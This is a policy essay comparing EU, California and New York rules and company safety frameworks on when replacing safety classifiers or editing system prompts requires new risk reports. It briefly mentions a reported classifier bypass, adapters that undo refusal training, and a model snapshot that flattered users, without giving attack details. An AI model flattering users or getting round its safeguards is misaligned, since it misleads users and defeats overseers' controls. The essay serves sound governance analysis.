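The EU's AI Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks, regardless of how its provider puts it on the market. According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is therefore a system, and the GPT model inside it is one component. The definitions don't make clear whether a safety classifier is part of the model or a separate component of the system.

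The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will enforce the AI Act, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The Commission found it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, because developers distill models, quantize them and merge their weights. It therefore chose a broad reading, in which a model begins with its large pre-training run and everything the provider does to it afterward, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle". The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the result of the provider's later changes as "never a new model".

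On this reading, all the dated snapshots of GPT-4o and the version that flattered its users in April 2025 are one model if they come from one pre-training run. That definition would be useless for checking a refusal rate, but the Commission uses it to establish that the provider's duties continue when a model is changed. The provider has to keep the technical documentation up to date and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce "systemic risks" for as long as the model exists. This doesn't make an old test result any more reliable. If anything, the provider has to keep checking whether the result still holds.

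The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in the systemic-risk class. A provider can contest this by showing that the model lacks the relevant capabilities, but the European Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for leaving the class. Classification therefore depends on what the model could do without safeguards, which count only toward meeting the duties that follow from it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights and therefore their pre-training run, so they are presumably one model under the Act, regardless of the classifiers Anthropic puts around them.

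### When another company makes the change

The rule is different for a company that modifies somebody else's model. It becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification leads to a significant change in "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". As an indicator, the Commission compares the computing power used for the modification with that used to train the original:

$$C_{\text{mod}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}.$$

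A company that modifies a model but cannot find out or estimate $C_{\text{orig}}$ uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original is in the systemic-risk class, and 3.3 × 10²² if not. Suppose the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The limit is then 2 × 10²⁵ for a company that knows this figure, and a sixth of that for a company that doesn't. A modification that falls between the two limits could therefore make only the second company a new provider.

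Compute is easy to count, and the Commission reasons that a modification this large will probably change the risk in ways the original provider could not foresee. It concedes that few modifications reach the limit today. But some of the most consequential changes take little compute. An adapter that undoes a model's training to refuse might take less than a thousandth of the original compute, yet it could well cause a significant change in systemic risk, which is the Commission's actual test. The guidelines leave room to judge such cases individually. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one third of the original compute.

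Adding a new system prompt or classifier to a model doesn't train the model further, so it can't meet the compute test. The company that adds it may still be the provider of an AI system and have separate duties as one.

The Act's definition of "substantial modification" for high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine, could cover both kinds of change. A change after release counts if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Once the high-risk rules apply, such a change will require a new assessment. This definition is closer than the model rules to the definition of sameness used earlier, because it depends on the effect of a change and not on the layer where it happens. It also gives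 providers a reason to describe likely updates in advance.

### The Code of Practice

The guidelines determine who has duties, while the EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes how a provider can meet them. Under the July 2025 code, a provider writes a report for each systemic-risk model, including its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has grounds to believe that those reasons no longer hold in some material respect. Further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a serious incident or a better testing method can give such grounds. If the provider makes a deliberate change that requires an update, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

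A change therefore triggers an update if it weakens the argument for safety. A classifier that blocks more attacks strengthens that argument. For Fable 5, the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported was the better candidate for a trigger, because it gave some reason to doubt the safeguards before anyone replaced them. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because it gave access only to tasks that the company had blocked as a precaution. If that was right, the original reasons for accepting the risk still held, and the bypass did not require an update.

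The code also lets a provider rely on an earlier assessment if the new model is at least as safe as the one assessed. Roughly, the new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario or score higher on quick tests of dangerous capability, and it must have no known differences, such as in its safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk. Matching weights would satisfy most of these conditions, but the provider would still have to compare the safeguards. Relying on the earlier assessment therefore comes close to claiming that the two models are the same with respect to one particular risk.

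### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and other "material modifications". *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law does not define "substantially modified", the phrase that determines whether a changed model needs another report.

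A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The state therefore enforces a threshold the company wrote. Developers with less revenue must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't need a framework, so outsiders may not know what criterion they use.

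SB 53 leaves open whether a classifier is part of the model. It defines an AI model broadly, as "an engineered or machine-based system" that works out from its input how to generate outputs. A regulator could argue that the weights and classifiers together make up that system. A developer could answer that a frontier model must also be "trained on a broad data set", which describes the network but not the classifier in front of it. The law defines a model weight as a parameter "in a frontier model", so the weights are part of the model, but the text doesn't limit the model to its weights.

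New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law closely follows California's. The trigger in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's word for word. But New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, including the decision about substantial modification, while California requires only a description of its approach, so a vague criterion might satisfy California but not New York. In New York, a large developer that fails to publish a required report faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up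 to $3 million after that.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it after any "material change". The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could replace all its classifiers without having to renew it.

Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This prohibition might matter when a developer weakens a safeguard and leaves the old system card online. The card was accurate when the developer published it, but the laws don't specify whether leaving it unchanged counts as making the statement again. Quoting the old robustness figures in a new sales document would be harder to defend.

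### What has to be written down

A transparency report in either state must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside testers took part. The laws do not require a snapshot name, the date of each test or a list of the active safeguards. A report can therefore comply fully even if readers can't tell which configuration produced its results. Developers may use a system card as the report, and system cards usually contain more than the laws require.

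The EU's AI Act requires somewhat more documentation. Its annexes call for providers to give companies that build on a model the versions of relevant software and a description of how the model interacts with other software. Regulators can also request the results of the provider's evaluations. But the Act does not require providers to publish these documents, so independent researchers may never see them.

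Official testers depend on what the provider gives them. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation program, saves the model name, the settings and the versions of its own software packages with each run, but it cannot record a classifier version that the provider does not disclose. Anthropic gives no version label for either the old or the new safeguards in its post about CAISI's tests of Fable 5, so a later tester can tell them apart only by date.

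From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to revise the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", taking into account whether parties other than the developer can verify them. This requirement does not cover the term "substantially modified".

### What makes developers reassess a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, separates a model's abilities from the safeguards around it. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it analyzes a newly released model if it considers that model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. It also promises to analyze a model it uses internally within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment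 or automated research. Replacing a safeguard such as a classifier meets neither condition.

Anthropic makes a different commitment about safeguards. When a Risk Report describes one, the company will either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. It also promises to try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. For chemical and biological weapons, it promises classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose. The policy therefore lets Anthropic replace a classifier any number of times, as long as each replacement is good enough, so the classifier in use may not be the one described in a report.

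A Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months after that. If Anthropic replaced a classifier the day after the first report's cutoff, almost seven months could pass before a Risk Report mentioned the change. Fable 5 went through three combinations of classifiers in about two months. Anthropic can announce a change sooner, as it did with both of Fable 5's changes, but it does so by choice and not because of the reporting schedule.

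OpenAI also considers capability first. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company has committed to keep reassessing them. The 2025 framework also covers a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply as a result. Removing a classifier could meet that test, but routine retraining probably would not unless it changed the level of protection.

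OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, added in May 2026 for the new laws, applies the company's risk process to models deployed outside the company and, in some cases, to internal ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. A new classifier around the same weights would not meet that condition or Anthropic's.

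### One new classifier under every rule

When Fable 5 returned on July 1, 2026, it had the same name, no announced change to its weights and a new cybersecurity classifier. The table shows how each rule applies to the new classifier and to an edit of an app's system prompt. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies are applied as if each company had made the same changes to one of its own models.

| Rule | What it depends on | New classifier | Edited system prompt |
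|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, change by the provider | Pre-training run | Same model, but the duty to keep assessing risk continues | Same |
| EU guidelines, change by another company | Training compute | No new model | No new model |
| EU Code of Practice | Reasons for accepting the risk | Probably no update if protection improves | Update only if those reasons relied on the old prompt |
| SB 53 and, from 2027, the RAISE Act | The developer's test of "substantially modified" | Unclear | Unclear, but a small edit is unlikely to count |
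| Anthropic, analysis between reports | Capability or risk of a model | No | No |
| Anthropic, regular Risk Report | Catastrophic risk and safeguards | Mention if noteworthy and within the report's subjects | Mention if it changes a described safeguard |
| OpenAI | Capability and conditions of deployment | Only if earlier reports no longer apply | Only if earlier reports no longer apply |
| Google DeepMind | Capability and performance | No | No |

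None of these rules clearly required a new public report on July 1. Anthropic's policy changed slightly on July 8, when the version described here took effect, but the classifier change would still have belonged in a later Risk Report at most. Anthropic published a post about the new classifier that included some of what a transparency report must contain, such as the involvement of an outside tester. The post gave one block rate, for the technique Amazon had reported, and no new assessment of the whole system.

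What the classifier blocks also matters. Anthropic's policy sets capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not for cyberattacks by users. A Risk Report has to cover at least the areas with thresholds. Under SB 53, helping somebody make a biological weapon can count toward "catastrophic risk", but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In either case, the law requires a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Much of what the July classifier blocks, such as a programmer's request to find a flaw, falls far short of that level of harm.

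Both sets of rules apply much more clearly to the biology classifier that Anthropic replaced on August 6. That update also let more requests through, whereas the July update blocked more. Most of the newly allowed requests were probably harmless, but if only one of the two updates had required a new assessment of catastrophic risk, it should have been the August one. A rule based on how many users notice a change would have required the assessment for the July update instead.

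A change to a system prompt can also have a large effect but little legal weight. Deleting the safety instructions from the claude.ai prompt could change users' experience more than a new snapshot would, given how much that prompt reduced harmful answers from Fable 5.1. Yet the American laws would probably not require a report, because most of those answers concern topics such as drugs and self-harm, not catastrophes. European law might reach further, because its definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on public health and fundamental rights, as long as the risk comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely.

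### Fast patches and outdated safety cases

There is a good argument for regulating changes to safeguards lightly. Attackers keep looking for new ways around a classifier, so one that never changes becomes less effective. In 2024 Anthropic planned for "rapid retraining, validation, and testing of classifiers", and it now promises to begin deploying mitigations immediately for the most severe bypasses. Both American laws require a report before or together with the release of a substantially modified model. If every retrained classifier counted as a substantial modification, a developer that found a dangerous vulnerability would have to leave it unfixed until the report was ready. The developer might also delay small fixes so that one report could cover several of them.

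A second advantage of a light rule is that developers don't have to explain each patch to the people the patch is meant to stop. This advantage is weaker than the first, because both states already let developers redact information for security reasons if they describe the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

One reason for a strict rule is that people rely on published safety cases, which set out why a developer believes a product is safe enough to release. Anthropic's case for Fable 5 depended on its classifiers. Once those classifiers change, the tests in the system card describe protection that customers no longer have. The new protection may be better, but somebody has to test it, because a classifier retrained to stop one technique can become worse at stopping another. The developer is also a poor judge of which changes deserve attention, for the reasons given in the earlier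 discussion of who decides what is material.

These arguments conflict only if testing and publication have to come before the patch. A rule could let a developer deploy an urgent fix at once, as long as it logged the date, the services affected and a version label the same day, and published a comparison of the old and new safeguards within a fixed period. Both states already give a large developer that materially changes its safety framework 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. It is odd that neither sets a fixed deadline for explaining the replacement of a safeguard that the framework describes.

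Loosening a safeguard is rarely urgent in the same way, so there the comparison should come first. It need not take long. A developer can run a new classifier on saved transcripts of attacks that the old one stopped. If the new one stops all of 300 randomly chosen transcripts, the share it misses among attacks of that kind is, with 95% confidence, below about

$$\frac{3}{300}=1\%.$$

The comparison would show whether the update had weakened protection that the published safety case relied on, though it wouldn't cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, and attackers will adapt to the new version. For most retrained classifiers, a developer could run the comparison in an afternoon, so the need for speed justifies postponing a full report but not skipping it.
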